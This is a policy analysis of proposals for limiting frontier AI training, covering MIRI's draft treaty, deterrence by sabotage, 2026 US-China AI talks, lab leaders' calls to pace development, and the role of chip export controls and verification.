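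*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents MIRI's draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China could also impose broader economic sanctions on states that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues expect a pact between those two countries alone to hold for only a couple of years before the next country caught up. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that about a third of 204 cases of sanctions since 1914 had at least partly succeeded. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier version of their list and accepted only 5 of the 40 cases it counted as successes. Either way, sanctions led by the two largest economies would put heavy pressure on a small country, but neither could easily impose them on the other, and those two are the most able to cheat.

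### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a faster response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it fears the project would give the rival lasting dominance. If every state knows this, none has much reason to seek such dominance through AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading powers are already in it.

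The possible attacks escalate from spying to covert interference with a training run, then to cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally to bombing. The paper recommends that governments make these steps clear in advance, so that a rival does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. It also suggests building data centres far from cities. Unlike Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of airstrikes to enforce a treaty, this deterrence needs no agreement, vote or international inspectors.

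Sabotage can be quick, but its effects may not last. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer may lose only the work done since it last saved a clean copy of the model. A longer delay would require destroying the chips or the power supply, which is much closer to war.

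Critics also doubt that governments would know when to act. Nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable event, a missile launch. AI improves gradually, and nobody knows which training run will produce a dangerous model. A government might strike too late, or attack a project that was never dangerous. The forecaster Peter Wildeford raised these problems soon after the paper appeared. Algorithmic progress makes them worse, because satellites cannot detect a better training method. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence worked in the Cold War without perfectly clear red lines, and that a state can watch for attempts to automate AI research.

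The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could escalate. Under mutual assured destruction, each side promised to retaliate if attacked, so both were safe as long as neither struck first. Sabotage requires a state to strike first, possibly against a nuclear-armed country and on uncertain intelligence. Even a cyberattack on a power station could cut off electricity to hospitals and homes. Fear of attack would also give governments a reason to bury their data centres, split them up and hide their activity, which would make a training limit harder to verify.

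The threat of attack is most believable against weaker states, as Israel showed when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Between the United States and China, it might still discourage the most reckless projects, but either country would have to weigh an uncertain delay to the other's project against the risk of nuclear war. An inspection agreement's register of chips would give each side a list of targets, a danger Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in other inspections. But the agreement would also let a worried government ask for a ten-day halt and an inspection, when otherwise it could only attack or wait.

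## What the United States and China have agreed, and what a limit would require of them

A limit on training would have to start with the United States and China, because nearly every frontier developer is in one or the other. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. By the American account, they also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to limit training.

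### Who would have to join

Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that American companies can use about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies, and that American models are about eight months ahead. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Both periods are far shorter than the two-year lead in Scott Alexander's example of a pause by one country.

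Even with a tenth of America's computing power, China could exceed any limit proposed so far. Epoch AI estimated that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. If American companies used 12 million of them, Chinese companies had 1.2 million, enough for twelve simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting about a month.

The gap in chip production is wider. Fist and colleagues put the American advantage at 50 to 100 times, but that advantage depends on other countries. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American firms design. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A register of chips would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

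Taiwan would be difficult to include in a treaty because China claims it and would not accept it as a party. The International Atomic Energy Agency has dealt with the same problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites since the 1970s under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

A limit would also need to cover data centres in other countries. According to Fist and colleagues, the White House says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. A limit that applied only on American and Chinese soil would have missed that training run. An AI agreement could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) by making each government responsible for its own companies' training runs, wherever they rent the computers.

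### The record of 2026

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date for it. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) still called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

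The next proposals came from companies. On 4 June Anthropic published a post calling for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. The post, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warned that AI systems may soon be able to design their own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic did not offer to stop alone, arguing that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less.

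On 28 July, staff at rival companies jointly asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", did not say that it was necessary yet. Fortune (2026) lists among the signatories Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The AI Daily Brief counted more than 1,100 signatories from frontier laboratories.

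The break-in at Hugging Face had made the request more urgent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". The dilemma is that a laboratory that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others.

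OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Around the same time, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he hoped for voluntary slowdowns and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

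Amodei went further on 12 September, in an essay arguing that the leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right". Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, with offices, badges and laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also wanted the United States and other democracies to help laboratories agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. These democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

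Eight days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular meetings followed. Putting AI into the trade talks lets the negotiators bargain over chips and safety together. But a quarrel over tariffs can also stop the AI talks, and economic officials lead them rather than people who know how to verify an arms agreement.

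During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China committed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House text uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reports no major breakthroughs. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

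Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, states settled such details within five months by adopting a convention that requires a government to report any nuclear accident whose radiation might cross a border, and lists the facts it must supply. A channel also works only if officials are willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

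Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the agreement he announced afterwards was that AI should not launch major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

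It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, still described it as scheduled for that month. No results on testing have become public.

Two more proposals followed on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested Pachocki's perplexity scale as the measure. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

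None of this requires the United States or China to restrict a training run. Their September commitments are about communication, the Shenzhen understanding has no published text, and the White House accord that American companies signed in September is voluntary.

### Amodei's four levels of agreement

Amodei's essay ranks possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that develops better versions of itself would be harder still, and a full pause would be the hardest.

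| Level | Closest proposal or agreement | Where the two governments stood in December 2026 | What a rival would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | Agreed in principle, by the American account | Conduct, mostly after the event |
| Testing before release | Bessent's exchange of testing methods; Manchester Compact | Under discussion | Results from the real model |
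| Speed limit | OpenAI's series of limits | No agreement | Work inside laboratories |
| Full pause | MIRI's draft treaty | No agreement; Bessent has ruled out a pause | Every large group of chips |

Testing would require more of China than of the United States in one respect, because many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and cannot withdraw a model that later fails a test.

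Amodei defends the speed limit by arguing that a country that slows from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares the limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. His argument holds only if both countries slow down. If American progress fell to half its present speed and China's stayed the same, an eight-month American lead would disappear in 16 months.

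Whether both countries would accept a limit also depends on what it caps. A cap on the rate of progress would roughly preserve the American lead, so China has reason to refuse it. A ceiling on capability, as OpenAI proposes, would stop the United States first and let China catch up. That is a better offer to China, but the United States would have to accept parity at each ceiling until both sides agreed to raise it. Cold War negotiators did not face this choice when they capped missiles, because the American and Soviet forces were already about equal.

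### MIRI's draft treaty

The most complete plan for a halt is the MIRI draft treaty that Scher and colleagues present. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council and could admit other states with influence over AI. A small council could change the rules quickly as the technology changed, but every other country would be accepting restrictions that two rivals could rewrite.

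The draft bans only new training runs, so people could keep using existing models, including some trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. It exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips that companies had already bought, so that inspectors could monitor those too. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

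The restrictions on research would affect few people directly. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Permitted medium-sized training runs would have to use methods from an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The draft is this strict partly because progress can come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the compute needed to about a seventh.

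Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty would have drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI abilities, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments could misuse their new powers. To the concern about misuse, they reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence. But that would require someone to learn how to control one, which they think developers are not on course to do.

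Keeping the chips is another compromise, because under the draft a state that broke away could start a forbidden training run almost at once. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, that state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and experts agreed that their methods worked.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency, and adding restrictions as governments become more worried. The incident channel resembles the start of that process, although neither government has described it that way.

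### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration puts American leadership in AI first. When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked (Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called Amodei's proposal an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that protect them from competitors.

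Chinese critics make much the same accusation. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the analyst Zhang Xiaorong, who thinks the American leaders want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University expects the cost of tests and audits to slow smaller competitors more than the leaders. The newspaper notes that Amodei's essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power.

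Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) found similar timing in June. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale three days before it proposed a way to pause, and released two new models five days after the proposal.

The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether the companies are sincere. A company that sincerely feared AI but expected its rivals to continue if it stopped would call for rules and keep building, and so would one that cared only about profit. Sacrifices are better evidence, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made some, though far smaller than stopping would be. OpenAI paused some training after the break-in and postponed its share sale while it worked on safety, and Anthropic gave outsiders access to its offices.

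The proposal would trouble China even if Amodei's motives were pure. In the same essay, he says that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", supports continued controls on chip exports and wants democracies to stay ahead. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. China is unlikely to sign a limit if the limit's best-known advocate presents it as compatible with keeping China behind.

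Fudan's researchers also doubt that a pause could work. They argue that nobody can yet verify one, that models would change several times during the negotiations, and that thousands of companies and universities develop AI. The number of developers matters less for a limit on very large training runs, which few organisations can afford. A stronger objection is that the more classified work American AI companies do, the harder it will be to let Chinese inspectors near their computers. In May, the American military agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks.

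Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, take the dangers seriously but are unsure that slowing down would do more good than harm. They find evidence that AI is coming close to automating AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They also worry that governments would write bad rules or favour a few companies.

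Fist and colleagues would rather prepare than slow down now. Under their proposal, governments and companies would agree in advance how much automation of AI research is too risky. A company that crossed that line would move people and computers from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Other countries would still need to check that the company had done so. Fist and colleagues warn that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

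### Chip exports as leverage

Like Chris McGuire, Fist and colleagues think a larger American lead would give Washington more influence in negotiations. They believe the lead could grow from eight months to more than two years if the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, protected its models from theft and stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models (distillation).

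Their figures suggest that roughly 80% to 90% of the computing power Chinese companies use comes from foreign chips. For every 100 units of computing power that American companies produce, China produces one or two, but Chinese companies use about ten. Fist and colleagues name four ways Chinese companies get this foreign computing power: sales that Washington has approved, smuggling, chips that foreign factories make for companies secretly acting for Chinese buyers, and renting from foreign cloud companies.

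Other evidence is broadly consistent with this. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. A report Fist co-wrote gives a middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Smugglers may therefore have brought in at least 70% as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025. Both figures come from people who favour or enforce strict controls. Huawei had also stockpiled parts that TSMC had made for an intermediary.

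China's production of AI chips is small but enough to break a training limit. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was about four fifths as fast as an H100, so 200,000 of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 18 days. Export controls can slow China down and make its models more expensive to run, but they cannot enforce a training limit on it.

Others argue that the controls make an agreement less likely. In a November editorial, China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. The consultancy Sinolytics reports in *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* that Beijing sees the MATCH Act, an American bill to tighten controls on chip-making machines, as a possible trigger for renewed escalation. China can retaliate. In October 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many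 industries need, and within weeks the United States suspended some of its own controls in a truce.

China's interest in American chips is also limited. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. China had already made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, and the controls have given Chinese companies a further reason to buy from domestic suppliers. If China continues on this course, an offer of chips will be worth less to it each year.

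Export controls also affect what inspectors could see. When a Chinese company rents American chips in Thailand, the cloud provider knows roughly how many it uses and for how long. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The new rules may reduce China's computing power, but they also push its developers towards domestic and smuggled chips, which a foreign register would be least likely to cover. However, a training agreement would also need the chip registry and location checks that Fist and colleagues recommend to combat smuggling.

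The two views can be partly reconciled, because pressure helps a negotiation only when the other side can end the pressure by agreeing. If the United States intends to keep its controls whatever China does, China gains nothing by accepting a limit. A more promising offer would be to supply chips in stages to Chinese data centres that inspectors monitor, and to stop if China expelled the inspectors. This would help a rival catch up, and Fist and colleagues would object that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American users. But they concede that even a two-year lead would be fragile, since spies could steal the leading model and better methods would eventually spread dangerous abilities anyway.

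### What each government would have to accept

A binding treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the US Senate. A president could make a political agreement without those votes, but a successor could drop it, as Trump dropped the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. American companies would have to admit inspectors whom China trusted, including at sites where some of the computers are used for government work.

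China would have to declare its chips, including smuggled ones. In declaring those, its companies would admit how they got around American law and perhaps expose their suppliers, so they would probably be honest only if the United States promised not to prosecute. China would also have to open its chip factories to inspectors and let them question engineers.

Both governments could do much of the preparation before accepting any limit. Fist and colleagues want them to use the AI dialogue to compare guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification technologies each would trust. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on those technologies. Fist and colleagues also propose a contest in which teams run small data centres under mock agreements, with prizes for cheating without being caught and for proving that another team has cheated. Government institutes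 could enter, and the results would give negotiators a better idea of what inspectors can detect.
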